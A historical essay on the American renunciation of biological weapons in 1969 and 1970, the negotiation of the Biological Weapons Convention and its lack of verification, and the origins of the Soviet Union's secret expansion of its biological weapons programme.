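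In October Nixon's scientific adviser, DuBridge, had also urged Kissinger to publicize any renunciation extensively, because earlier policy had left "a large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity". Vietnam was the main source of that distrust, but Nixon conceded nothing there in November. NSDM 35 exempted tear gas and herbicides from the promise not to use chemical weapons first, and it directed the State Department to tell the Senate that the Geneva Protocol did not forbid them. In December DuBridge reported a favourable public response and advised finding a policy to answer critics of tear gas and herbicides. The White House did not order an end to military herbicide use in Vietnam until December 1970. The war therefore helps explain why Nixon wanted a popular disarmament announcement, and why he chose a weapon his forces were not using.

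The arms talks with Moscow are a plausible motive with less support in the documents. Negotiations on strategic nuclear weapons had opened in Helsinki on 17 November, and a gesture of restraint could have improved the atmosphere there. Nixon also introduced his decisions as "major initiatives in the disarmament field". But he asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return, and NSDM 35 did not mention the talks or the Soviet Union. He also endorsed a British draft treaty that, he said, only Canada had supported so far.

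Some historians also think that Nixon wanted to tell poorer states that biological weapons were useless. This would have been a natural aim for anyone who accepted Meselson's argument against pioneering a cheap means of mass killing. But the public texts were badly suited to it, because Nixon described the weapons' consequences as "massive" while the doubts about their military value stayed mostly in secret papers. A government looking for such a weapon might still have been impressed that the strongest military power had tested biological weapons for years and decided to do without them. If so, Nixon's example would have done more to discourage proliferation than his explanation did.

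Nixon never had to rank these motives, because they all favored the same decision. The best explanation for the timing is that the Defense Secretary wanted to be rid of a political liability, military leaders cared more about chemical weapons, and Nixon saw a way to look like a peacemaker without giving up much. It is harder to establish whether fear of epidemics also influenced him, because that fear would have led to the same decision. The decision on toxins is a partial test of this, because toxins cannot cause epidemics.

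### Were toxins biological weapons?

Nixon did not mention toxins in his announcement. He had only asked for recommendations on disposing of bacteriological weapons, but *Time* reported that he had ordered the destruction of "deadly toxins". The *New York Times* reported that the agencies disagreed about whether toxins counted as chemical or biological agents, and the Defense Department prepared a talking paper on the story, which appears in the State Department's collection. The classification mattered because the United States had kept the right to retaliate with chemical weapons but had renounced biological ones entirely.

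On 18 December Michael Guhin of the NSC staff explained the toxin problem to Kissinger in a memorandum. The programme was small and was producing toxins only for research. In Wampler's summary of the memorandum, the stockpile consisted of 23,000 cartridges containing a lethal toxin, a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating one, and tiny research quantities of shellfish poison and snake venom. The Joint Chiefs thought only the incapacitating toxin was worth further research and development. Guhin recommended that the government define toxins as chemicals and then decide their future based on their usefulness as chemical weapons.

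DuBridge also thought that toxins were chemicals, arguing that biological agents are distinguished by their ability to replicate, which toxins lack. This was sound science, and it meant that Nixon's public reason for renunciation did not apply to toxins. A toxin can kill the people it reaches but cannot spread from them to others or become established in a region's wildlife. If the danger of uncontrolled spread had been the only reason for giving up biological weapons, the government could have kept toxins without contradicting itself.

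On 31 December 1969, Kissinger issued *National Security Study Memorandum 85*, which ordered a review of toxins by 16 January 1970. He asked about production methods, the military usefulness of toxins and the effect on the country's international position. Senior officials were still learning the subject. Mauroni was struck by minutes in which a Navy captain from the State Department had to explain to Kissinger what a toxin is and how it differs from a nerve agent. A paper titled "What Policy for Toxins?" circulated privately outside the government in January. The Meselson CBW Archive lists it among the key documents of the decision, and it later appeared in the *Congressional Record*.

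The review produced three options. The broadest was to keep the right to make toxins by any method for retaliation. A narrower option was to give up toxins extracted from living organisms but allow those that chemists could synthesise. The strictest was to renounce all toxins, however they were made, and do only defensive research.

The Joint Chiefs wanted the broadest option. In a paper that the Defense Department forwarded on 12 February, they stressed the need to keep open the possibility of developing and stockpiling toxins from either source. This was consistent with the official reasoning about chemical weapons. If toxins were chemicals, and the country needed chemical weapons to deter an enemy, how the toxins were made should not matter. But the Chiefs saw little military promise in most of the toxins the country had, so they were mainly defending freedom of action.

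In *Memorandum From the President's Science Adviser*, DuBridge (1970) recommended keeping only synthetic toxins. He thought this would satisfy most of Nixon's critics because the military would no longer need a biological production plant at Pine Bluff. He expected that giving up synthetic toxins as well would reassure them little more and would restrict the Defense Department's future work. He also worried that excluding synthetic toxins might make it unclear which chemicals the government allowed.

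In a memorandum of 12 February, David Packard, Laird's deputy, set out the Defense Department's position, which also favoured work on synthesis. But he acknowledged that the United States could not yet make toxins chemically. The compromise would therefore have allowed only toxins that the country could not yet produce, so in the short term it offered almost no more military capability than a complete ban. It would also have shown other governments that the United States was still interested in toxins as weapons.

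In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Gerard Smith argued for giving up all toxins. He saw no persuasive reason to add them to the lethal chemical agents that the United States already had or planned, and he thought that trying to do so would do far too much political harm. He expected that keeping the option would damage the favourable effect, "and even the credibility", of the November announcement, make it harder to win support for the British treaty and to ratify the Geneva Protocol, and that it might encourage other countries to take an interest in toxins. He also rejected the objection that renouncing synthetic toxins would stop the government from treating biological and chemical weapons separately in negotiations or from insisting on verification of a chemical treaty.

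Smith's argument depended on what other people would believe, not on whether toxins were dangerous to mankind or even biological. DuBridge was also concerned with credibility, but he expected the public to accept a distinction based on the production process. Smith's advice was safer, because outsiders looking at a stock of toxin weapons would have had to take the government's word for how it had made them.

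Kissinger reportedly reversed his position during the review. Nixon chose the strictest option, and the White House announced it on 14 February 1970. It explained that making toxins in quantity would require plants much like those for biological agents, so other countries could not tell which a plant was producing. NSDM 44 followed on 20 February. Nixon renounced producing toxins for military operations, stockpiling them and using them in retaliation, whether they came from organisms or chemical synthesis. He limited future work to defensive research.

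The explanation about plants only partly accounts for the decision. It is a good reason to stop extracting toxins from organisms, but a factory that synthesised them would not need to resemble a germ plant. Smith's broader point about credibility explains the rest, since toxins had so little military value that a complicated rule was hardly worth defending. Even so, the White House had now accepted that a government that renounces a weapon should avoid activities that look like making it.

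Nixon did not apply this principle to the laboratories. NSDM 35 still permitted the study of offensive aspects, and a foreign government would have found secret defensive research as hard to judge as a toxin plant. In July 1970 Guhin, a member of Kissinger's staff, pointed out to Kissinger that even Kissinger's own statements showed no clear understanding of whether the new policy required classified biological research. In February 1971 the Under Secretaries Committee asked for a special committee to define the research programme more precisely and decide which parts should be secret. In the first annual review, only one possible candidate for secrecy had been identified, the characteristics of warning systems, which an enemy might otherwise learn to evade.

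A plant that can produce weapons in quantity is a greater threat than a small laboratory, so it was reasonable to close the plant and keep the laboratory. But a suspicious government would have seen secret work continue and would not have known which work the Americans had ruled out.

### Destroying the stockpile

DuBridge had warned in December 1969 that people would go on believing in the renunciation only if they saw the government carry it out, so he wanted good publicity for the destruction of the weapons. The destruction took time to begin. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of United States Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) lists laws of 1969 and 1970 that restricted the transport, testing and disposal of agents. Congress had passed these laws out of concern about the Army's handling of dangerous materials, and they now also applied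 to destroying the weapons.

Laird sent Nixon the Defense Department's plan, which covered all biological agents, toxins and associated weapons, on 6 July 1970. The attached inventory listed 220 pounds of anthrax, which supports Wheeler's description of a modest stock. Laird also planned to cut research and development from about $20 million a year to $10 million. The Defense Department would no longer need the Army's biological laboratories at Fort Detrick or the production plant at Pine Bluff, and would transfer both to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, as Nixon had suggested at the NSC meeting.

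This was a more serious commitment than a promise not to use the weapons. Wheeler had said the plant would take years to reactivate, so giving it up meant that any reversal would be slow and conspicuous. Nixon could not, however, remove the knowledge the Army had built up over a quarter of a century.

NSDM 35 had instructed the Director of Central Intelligence to keep watching other countries' biological programmes, and Nixon had told the public that this would protect the United States from surprise. But in February 1971 the Under Secretaries Committee reported that there was too little evidence to estimate confidently the size or composition of the Soviet stockpile of chemical and biological agents, and that information on China was "negligible". The United States was about to destroy its own weapons knowing little more about Soviet ones than Helms had been able to report in November 1969.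 The committee asked for more intelligence and for the military to correct the deficiencies in its defences as quickly as it could.

The Army destroyed all its biological weapons over the three years after the renunciation, mostly in 1971 and 1972. The Central Intelligence Agency, however, kept a small collection that included shellfish toxin and 100 grams of anthrax, in apparent violation of Nixon's orders. Tucker's statement in Issues in Science and Technology that the United States eliminated its entire stockpile in those three years is therefore true only of the Army's weapons. The Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies held hearings on the CIA's collection in September 1975. The witnesses included Richard Helms, who had been the agency's director when Nixon gave the orders.

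## Negotiating the Biological Weapons Convention, 1969 to 1975

Nixon renounced biological weapons unilaterally, and on the same day he endorsed a British draft treaty that would bind other governments too. Fred Mulley, the British minister responsible for disarmament, had first proposed such a treaty at the Geneva disarmament conference in the summer of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the conference, and neither liked the proposal at first.

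### The British draft of July 1969

Mulley wanted to repair the Geneva Protocol, which let governments keep the weapons and had gaps in its ban on using them. On 26 August, the British delegate I. F. Porter pointed out that some parties reserved the right to retaliate and also believed they could use the weapons first against any state outside the Protocol (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting*, 1969).

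The British proposed to deal with biological weapons first because they expected less resistance. Armies had used gas, and some governments were not ready to give it up. Chemical weapons were also harder to define, and a ban on them harder to check. Jozef Goldblat set out these arguments in *The Problem of Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1971), a history by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Porter added that disease was the only weapon that could multiply by itself. The British and Americans later argued that biological weapons were less controllable and predictable than gas, so they served a different military purpose, and a state that gave them up could not replace them with more gas. They also repeated the mistaken claim that nobody had ever used biological weapons.

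On 1 July 1969, a group of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General reported that the effects of some chemical and biological agents could be unconfined in space and time, endangering the attacker as much as the victim. They concluded that no nation would lose security if all such weapons disappeared. Nixon made much the same argument in November, but only about biological weapons.

Mulley presented his draft on 10 July. Each party would promise never to wage biological war, even in retaliation. It would not make or acquire biological agents of types and in quantities that had no peaceful justification, or the equipment for using them in war, and it would destroy any stocks within three months. The draft also banned research aimed at such production.

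Sources disagree about whether the British draft provided for inspection. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the Soviet programme, testified to Congress that American and Soviet negotiators deleted two key provisions of the draft, the ban on research and on-site verification, meaning inspections and other checks on whether parties comply (*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014). He is right about research. The draft, reprinted in full in CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), does not support him on verification, at least if he meant regular visits to laboratories and factories. Its only provisions of that kind are two procedures for complaints.

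A state that believed it had suffered a biological attack could complain to the Secretary-General, who would investigate without delay and report to the Security Council. A state that suspected another of making the weapons had to complain to the Council, and the Secretary-General would investigate only if the Council asked him to. All parties promised to cooperate with his investigators. Under the second procedure, an international team could in principle have entered a suspect laboratory, but any permanent member of the Council could have vetoed the visit.

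British ministers acknowledged that a ban could not be reliably verified. In November 1969, George Thomson told a member of Parliament, in an answer recorded in Hansard's *Geneva Disarmament Committee Draft Treaty*, that he had left out inspection because it would have to be so intrusive that many states would refuse it. Even then, it could not guarantee that nobody was making the agents in secret. Porter had told the conference in August that verification in the usual sense was "not possible in the biological weapon field". The first version of the draft, written four months before the American renunciation, also had no inspection.

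### The Soviet proposal to ban both

On 19 September 1969 the Soviet Union and eight other socialist delegations offered the UN General Assembly a different treaty, which would ban the development, production and stockpiling of both chemical and biological weapons. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, discussed it with Rogers in New York, according to the State Department's summary. Under the treaty, each government would police its own citizens and consult the others if problems arose. It would take effect only when all five permanent members of the Security Council had ratified it. France and China were not taking part in the Geneva talks, and the government in Beijing did not yet hold China's UN seat, so this requirement could have delayed the ban for years.

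The first version had no procedure for complaints. In April 1970 Hungary, Mongolia and Poland added a right to complain to the Security Council, along British lines. When other delegations objected that a permanent member could veto action, the Poles replied that nobody had yet devised a better system of security than the UN Charter.

The Western governments had two main objections. The draft banned "weapons", so a government might have been able to keep bulk agents as long as it did not load them into munitions. The Americans also said they would have no way to know whether the Soviet Union had destroyed its chemical arms.

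Many non-aligned governments argued, independently of the Soviet draft, for a joint ban on chemical and biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol had covered both, and they feared that splitting them would weaken it. The boundary between the two was also blurred, as the American dispute over toxins was about to show. Above all, they expected that once the great powers had banned biological weapons, which they did not want, they would lose interest in banning chemical weapons, which they did. Several cited the Test Ban Treaty of 1963, whose parties had promised to go on negotiating an end to all nuclear tests but were still testing underground. In August 1970 the twelve non-aligned members of the conference declared jointly that chemical and biological weapons should continue to be dealt with together.

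Critics had good reason to worry that a separate biological ban would delay a chemical one. The United States had separated the two programmes partly to protect its chemical arsenal, and its delegates told the conference that chemical weapons had obvious military uses. A treaty banning chemical weapons did not come into force until 1997. The British could still argue that delaying the biological ban would not have brought the chemical one any closer.

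### Moscow changes its position

On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies dropped the joint treaty and presented a draft covering only biological weapons and toxins. They said that the Western powers would not give up chemical weapons and that they wanted to break the deadlock and improve the international situation. They also adopted arguments they had rejected for nearly two years, including the claim that a separate ban would strengthen the Geneva Protocol, which they had previously said it would undermine. Soviet journals and newspapers commended this step-by-step approach without mentioning that the British had proposed it in 1968.

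Moscow had set a precedent in 1969 by suddenly accepting the American position on a sea-bed treaty. The speeches in Geneva do not show whether Soviet leaders already meant to break the new treaty. According to Leitenberg, by the end of 1971 they had secretly approved a massive expansion of their programme.

The reversal angered the governments that had supported the joint approach. Mexico's delegate could not understand how a separation that Moscow had called harmful could suddenly become beneficial. Sweden called the new treaty a very marginal measure because it applied to weapons that most governments considered militarily insignificant. These governments could not stop an agreement between the two chairmen, so they began trying to amend it.

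On 5 August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts. Twelve governments, including Britain, sponsored a revised text on 28 September, but the non-aligned members declined to co-sponsor it because the sponsors had not accepted all their proposals. The lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov records that the General Assembly commended the treaty on 16 December by 110 votes to none, with one abstention.

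### What the treaty requires

In Article I, the central provision of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), each party undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article also forbids weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes. Some of the wording came from smaller countries. Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, had asked for "never in any circumstances" to discourage reservations, and Sweden had wanted the ban to cover toxins however they were made.

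The negotiators defined the banned agents by purpose instead of listing them. A list would have gone out of date as biology advanced, which the British thought could happen quickly, and a government could have evaded it by working on a new agent. The purpose test also covers microbes undiscovered in 1972. But the same microbe may be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant, and nobody can tell which by examining it. The treaty also sets no limit on quantities. The word "protective" allows defensive programmes, so the research that Nixon had kept, including the study of how an enemy might attack, could continue. Goldblat expected the exception to lead to marginal violations and false accusations, and thought that less secrecy in biological research would reduce both.

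Article II gives parties nine months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy their agents and weapons or convert them to peaceful use. Earlier drafts had allowed three months, which was too short for the Americans. The treaty gives no one the right to observe the destruction. Canada had suggested that governments with stocks should at least notify the others when they had finished, but the treaty does not require this, so no government had to admit that it had possessed biological weapons.

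Article III forbids parties to pass the weapons to others, Article IV requires them to enforce the ban on territory they control, and Article V commits them to consult one another about any problems. They may consult through the United Nations, which mattered to states without diplomatic relations with each other.

Under Article VI a party that suspects a violation may complain to the Security Council, with its evidence, and all parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. This procedure was weak because the Soviet Union and the United States, whose compliance mattered most, were permanent members and could each veto an inquiry into their own conduct. Britain had wanted the Secretary-General to establish the facts before the Council considered the politics, at least when a state claimed to have been attacked.

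Article X gives parties the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of biology. Hungary had explained the equivalent clause in the joint draft as a way to spread scientific knowledge, above all to developing countries. The article made the treaty more attractive to governments that had no biological weapons to give up. It also committed parties to sharing equipment and skills that a dishonest recipient could turn to military use. Only Article III, which bans helping others to make weapons, limits this commitment. Other articles preserve the Geneva Protocol, commit parties to continue negotiating on chemical weapons, and allow withdrawal at three months' notice.

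### How the research ban and the stronger checks fell away

The treaty stems from the Soviet draft of March 1971, as the British minister Joseph Godber told Parliament (Hansard, 1971), so other states had to negotiate to restore anything that draft left out. The table compares the main provisions.

| Provision | British draft, as revised in 1970 | Soviet-bloc draft, March 1971 | Convention, 1972 |
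|---|---|---|---|
| Use of biological weapons | Expressly banned | Left to the Geneva Protocol | Left to the Geneva Protocol |
| Research aimed at production | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Complaint of an attack | Secretary-General investigates at once | Security Council | Security Council |
| Complaint of secret production | Security Council | Security Council | Security Council |
| Routine inspection | None | None | None |
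| Help for a state under threat | Yes, if the Council finds there was an attack | None | Yes, if the Council finds a danger from a violation |

Britain pushed hardest for the treaty to ban the use of biological weapons. Henry Hainworth, its ambassador to the conference, argued in August 1971 that governments with reservations to the Geneva Protocol would otherwise keep a legal right to retaliate with them, which might make their neighbours suspicious of innocent research. The Soviet side replied that the Protocol had settled the matter, and Poland added that it made no sense to forbid the use of weapons that everyone had to destroy. The American Joint Chiefs had blocked a promise of no first use under Johnson, but by September they had no biological weapons to protect. That month, according to CBW Events' *BWC Negotiations Chronology*, they told the Defense Secretary they were concerned that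 the treaty would not ban use.

The British did recover the promise of assistance from their 1968 working paper. It had disappeared from the drafts but returned just before the negotiations ended, according to The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018). Godber called the result the best compromise available.

They did not recover the ban on research. When the American delegation amended the British draft in 1970, it had been willing to extend the ban to toxins. But Goldblat's list of American objections to the Soviet draft in 1971 does not include the lack of a research ban. Such a ban would have been difficult to apply. Sweden had concluded in 1970 that any treaty would have to exempt research, and the American review had already found the line between defensive and offensive work blurred. Still, the British draft would have banned only research "aimed at production" of forbidden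 agents, not all military biology. Without that ban, a government could carry a project some way towards a weapon and claim that development had not begun.

The conference had also heard proposals for checks that stopped short of regular inspection:

- Sweden suggested "verification by challenge", under which a government under suspicion could clear itself by supplying information or inviting inspectors.
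- Yugoslavia wanted governments to publish lists of the institutions that had worked on these weapons or were capable of it.
- Japan proposed that the Secretary-General keep a roster of experts ready to investigate.

Most of the proposals had been designed for a treaty on both chemical and biological weapons, and they were dropped when the Soviet Union and the United States agreed on a treaty covering biological weapons alone. Britain had mentioned greater openness in research in 1968, but then decided that each government should regulate this for itself.

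### Did the American renunciation make the treaty possible, and weaken it?

The renunciation made American support for the convention possible. In 1968 Washington had not favoured a separate treaty on biological weapons, and in July 1969 James Leonard, the chief American negotiator, told the conference that his government was "not clear in our own minds" whether it wanted one. Nixon's orders of November settled the question. But the American example did not bring the treaty about by itself. The convention also needed the agreement of the Soviet Union, which opposed the British approach for another sixteen months.

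The claim that it also weakened the treaty is better supported than one might expect, because Leonard's delegation said as much in Geneva. Nixon's delegates gave the conference the military reasons he had left out of his announcement, arguing that biological weapons were too slow for retaliation and so deterred no one. Even if one state were known to have kept them, the delegates argued, others need not reconsider giving them up, so inspection was unnecessary. For chemical weapons, which the United States intended to keep until others gave theirs up, the same delegates insisted on reliable international verification, including inspection.

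A government that shared Meselson's view of the weapons could not have taken this position. Because the Americans had adopted the view that the weapons were useless, they could be lenient about other countries' compliance, but they also gave up what bargaining power they had. The Army began to destroy its stocks at Pine Bluff on 7 July 1971, before the two chairmen had presented their joint text. The United States also planned to open its old facilities to international visitors without requiring the Soviet Union to do the same.

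Yet the indifference to inspection came from the judgement that the weapon had little military value, not from disarmament, which followed from the same judgement. Britain, which did not have biological weapons either, had ruled out inspection before Nixon acted. His decision meant that the one Western government strong enough to press for inspection did not want to. Goldblat observed that once the great powers had decided they could do without biological weapons, negotiators easily solved or simply put aside the verification difficulties that had supposedly made a chemical treaty impossible.

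### Could anyone have obtained inspection?

The best defence of the negotiators is that Moscow would have refused international inspections. Soviet delegates told the conference that international control would mean foreign intruders in chemical and biological plants, with a controller in "every pharmacy, drug store, garage" or other place where somebody might make the weapons. They would accept an on-site inspection only if the Security Council ordered it, and Moscow had a veto there. Cross and Klotz write in *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention* that American officials at the time thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to agree to any on-site checks. Leonard himself called the treaty a "gentleman's agreement".

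There was also a technical argument against inspection. Growing microbes takes much the same equipment and methods for a vaccine as for a weapon, and production does not need a large or distinctive plant. Canada's delegates thought that anything beyond a complaints procedure would be futile because the risk of undetected evasion was so high. If they were right, inspection might have given governments false confidence.

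Egypt and France objected to a ban without adequate controls. Egypt's delegate warned in 1969 that such a ban would be purely fictitious. France refused to sign, and its representative told the General Assembly in November 1971 that the treaty set a dangerous precedent for disarmament without control. He said its parties would have to rely on their own means of observation, which only some states had. France passed its own law against biological weapons in 1972 and did not join the treaty until 1984.

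The evidence strongly supports the view that regular inspection was unattainable, but it is weaker for milder checks. The prospects for these were poor, since the Soviet Union resisted even a meeting of experts on verification, saying that technical details were a distraction from a political decision. However, neither Britain nor the United States made such checks a condition of a biological treaty, and nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have conceded to get one. Even if false, a compulsory list of facilities would have obliged the Soviet government to make specific claims, which Western intelligence agencies could have compared with satellite images and defectors' accounts.

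### Signature and ratification

The treaty opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 10 April 1972. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, which would hold the ratification documents, all signed that day.

American ratification took almost three years, and the main obstacle was again Vietnam. After hearings in March 1971, most members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee wanted to ratify the Geneva Protocol without Nixon's exemption for tear gas and herbicides, and they asked the administration to reconsider. The committee would not act on the Biological Weapons Convention until it had resolved the dispute over the Protocol. In December 1974 President Gerald Ford's administration gave up the first use of herbicides in war and most first use of tear gas, with limited exceptions, and on 16 December the Senate consented to both treaties.

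The convention needed 22 ratifications, including those of Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, the three governments that held the treaty documents. All three completed theirs on 26 March 1975, and the convention entered into force the same day. The Soviet Union then had until 26 December to destroy any biological weapons it possessed, but the convention did not require it to tell anyone whether it had done so.

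## Why the Soviet Union expanded its programme

In the nine months to December 1975, the Soviet Union was several years into building a new and much larger biological weapons programme instead of disarming. Its leaders had approved the programme at about the time their diplomats in Geneva agreed to ban such weapons.

### What the account rests on

Most of the American papers on Nixon's decision are open, so historians can follow it almost day by day. But according to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, every Soviet document on the offensive programme from that time is still secret, and the officers and officials who ran the programme have spoken of it only to deny that it existed or that it had an offensive purpose.

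Most of the story comes from scientists in Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that carried out much of the secret work. Some defected, and others stayed in Russia and later wrote memoirs or gave interviews. Even the managers among them lacked the clearance to know how the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, or the General Staff made decisions. They knew only what military colleagues let slip at work or socially. In an earlier article, Zilinskas warned that such testimony covers only the supposedly civilian part of the programme, while the Defence Ministry ran the larger and more important part in strict secrecy.

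Raymond Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg based their 2012 history of the Soviet programme largely on interviews. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reports that they interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists and dozens of other people over about a decade, and that Russia has made it a crime to divulge information about the programme. Their book runs to some 900 pages, but they still counted the motive for the expansion among the questions they could not resolve.

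In another set of interviews, held between 1990 and 1993, the American researcher John Hines and his colleagues questioned former Soviet planners about military strategy. Zilinskas notes that the two volumes of results do not contain the words "biology" or "biological". He thinks that very few officers on the General Staff ever knew of the programme, which had a higher classification than nuclear weapons.

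Even the date of the decision to expand the programme is uncertain. Leitenberg told Congress that the party's Central Committee approved the expansion at the very end of 1971. Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971, but also calls it the decision of 1972. A director of one of the institutes involved has dated the first of three joint party and government decrees to 1973. These dates probably refer to separate steps, with a secret order in 1971 and later decrees assigning work to particular institutes.

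### The older programme and its doubters

The Soviet programme was already more than forty years old when the leaders expanded it. Disease had killed more Russian soldiers than weapons had in the Russo-Japanese War, the First World War and the civil war, and 20 to 30 million people caught typhus in Soviet territory between 1918 and 1922. In 1928 the Revolutionary Military Council secretly ordered work on both biological attack and defence, on the advice of Yakov Fishman, who ran the Red Army's chemical agency. Leitenberg points out that neither Germany nor the United States was an enemy then and that no other country, except possibly France, had such a programme. The Soviet programme therefore did not begin as a response to an American one.

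Soviet leaders preferred to keep their biological weapons programme secret, even if that meant giving up its deterrent value. In February 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov, the defence commissar, said publicly that if enemies used gas or bacteria the Soviet Union was "fully prepared" to use them too, on the aggressor's own soil. Although this was an ordinary threat of retaliation, the civilian leaders considered it a gross indiscretion because they wanted the world to believe that only capitalist states had such weapons.

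Fishman and many other microbiologists fell victim to Stalin's purges, and the secret police put some of those they had arrested back to work in prison laboratories. The programme gained strength again after 1945, when the Red Army captured scientists and doctors from Ishii's unit in Manchuria. It also drew on American publications, including an article and a book on biological warfare that Theodor Rosebury, who had worked in the wartime American programme, published in the late 1940s. Some of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed called Rosebury's publications the main reason the Soviet government strengthened its programme in the 1950s. Their testimony supports Meselson's warning that a country which pioneers the weapon ends up teaching others, though most of this teaching had happened twenty years before his warning.

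By the late 1960s the programme had stalled. Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist who wrote a memoir, claimed that it was so unproductive that the military command considered closing it. Yet on 17 August 1967 the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers reviewed evidence of what they took to be a large and successful American chemical and biological warfare programme, and issued a decree ordering matching preparations. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former intelligence analyst, could not obtain the decree but found a reference to it in the index to the closed files. Perhaps the political leaders ordered a response to the Americans that the generals thought had little point.

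Defence Ministry officials who doubted the programme complained that it was not "solving problems" and thought that the Soviet Union no longer needed biological weapons now that its nuclear forces were growing. Kissinger's staff had reasoned in much the same way, and Zilinskas suggests that the American renunciation may have strengthened the doubters' view. If Nixon did hope to signal that the weapon was useless, some people in Moscow were ready to agree with him. But they were judging the weapon by what it had achieved so far, and their opponents would soon argue for it on the basis of what it might become.

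### Ovchinnikov's case

Soviet biology was weak for political reasons. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, had used doctored data to convince Stalin that his technique would double or triple crop yields. The state then suppressed the genetics that contradicted him, and his theories took three decades to lose their standing, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*. A few directors of physics and chemistry institutes hired geneticists under false pretences and let them continue their work. The government turned against Lysenko's teaching after Nikita Khrushchev, his last great patron, lost power in 1964, but his followers kept many senior posts. In the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology.

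Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with many Western contacts, could see how far behind his country was, and he had unusual access to the people who could fund an effort to catch up. He had joined the party at 28, and by 1970, at about 36, he was a full member of the Academy of Sciences. In the early 1970s he was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, and he also advised the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons development. A former student said he had impressed Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, with his imagination and knowledge.

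In 1970 or early 1971, by most accounts, Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum on the need to apply the new biology to weapons. The main witness is Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected in 1989. He had not read the memorandum, but friends in the Academy had told him what was in it. As he understood it, Ovchinnikov asked for a long-term commitment and large resources on the model of the Soviet nuclear project, and copied the approach of a physicist who had written to Stalin in 1938 about the need for nuclear weapons. That date is almost certainly wrong, since chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938. The mistake does not discredit the whole story, but details may have changed as it passed from person to person. Leitenberg's lecture slides, published by the University of Maryland (2013), also name the scientists Aleksandr Baev, Skryabin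 and Zhdanov as joint sponsors of the memorandum.

Ovchinnikov argued that genetic engineering, the direct alteration of an organism's hereditary material, would allow scientists to make microbes better suited to war than any found in nature. This addressed the doubters' objections, because they had judged biological weapons by methods that he now described as obsolete. He could add that the American Defense Department was likely to try to develop such microbes too.

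He was still offering a forecast. Baev later dated the beginning of genetic engineering to American work published in 1972 and 1973. He recalled that his own interest began with a paper in *Nature* of 22 November 1969, three days before Nixon's announcement, and grew when he heard that Congress had set aside $10 million for genetics in the 1971 budget. Soviet scientists therefore got their first hints of the new field from open Western science and saw in them a military opportunity that nobody had yet demonstrated.

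Meselson had also expected biological weapons to improve, and saw that as a reason to stop developing them. Ovchinnikov had a similar expectation but concluded that the Soviet Union should keep developing them, because he assumed the other side would go ahead whatever the Soviet Union did. The American officials had also considered the possibility of technological surprise, but they thought defensive research was enough of a precaution.

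He may not have cared much about the weapon itself. Several scientists interviewed for the 2012 history said that he had no personal interest in this research and used it to gain influence and direct money to people he favoured. He is supposed to have said that the Central Committee would never support a proposal for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas concedes that the remark may be apocryphal. In his slides, Leitenberg also calls the motive "parochial", describing it as competition for money to do molecular genetics.

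A director of Ovchinnikov's old institute has given a more flattering version, in which Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership that the country needed protection against biological threats, both natural and "competitive". This is close to the official Russian position that the work was defensive. But the director had no wish to embarrass the institute, and this account still confirms that Ovchinnikov persuaded the party leaders and that the money followed.

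### Smirnov, the generals and the 1971 decree

Ovchinnikov still needed the General Staff's support. Brezhnev took little interest in military questions and left decisions about weapons to the Defence Ministry. Andrian Danilevich, a senior General Staff officer whom Hines interviewed, said that Brezhnev trembled when an exercise required him to decide on the use of nuclear weapons. But once Brezhnev let it be known that he favoured a scheme, officials understood that "there is an opinion" and carried the scheme out without question.

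The main advocate within the General Staff was Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor whom Domaradskij called "our apologist for biological warfare". Smirnov had headed the Red Army's medical service in the Second World War and then served as Minister of Health until Stalin lost confidence in him in 1952. After Stalin's death he took charge of the directorate responsible for biological warfare, and he ran it and its successor until he retired in 1985.

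Ovchinnikov gave Smirnov an argument to use against the officials who thought his programme useless. If the Americans were applying the new genetics to weapons, the failure of the Soviet programme's old methods was not a safe reason to close it. Zilinskas believes that Smirnov made this argument and claimed that Washington had merely moved its work from the Army to universities and private companies. No record of what Smirnov told his colleagues is available, so this is a reconstruction from his position and later Soviet claims.

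The leadership issued a top-secret edict in 1971 that gave high priority to modern biotechnology for military purposes and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. The General Staff replaced Smirnov's directorate with a new one, the 15th, to run the enlarged programme. A second edict, in 1974, extended the new biology to medicine, agriculture and industry. Ovchinnikov had wanted this civilian investment and obtained it by first securing military investment.

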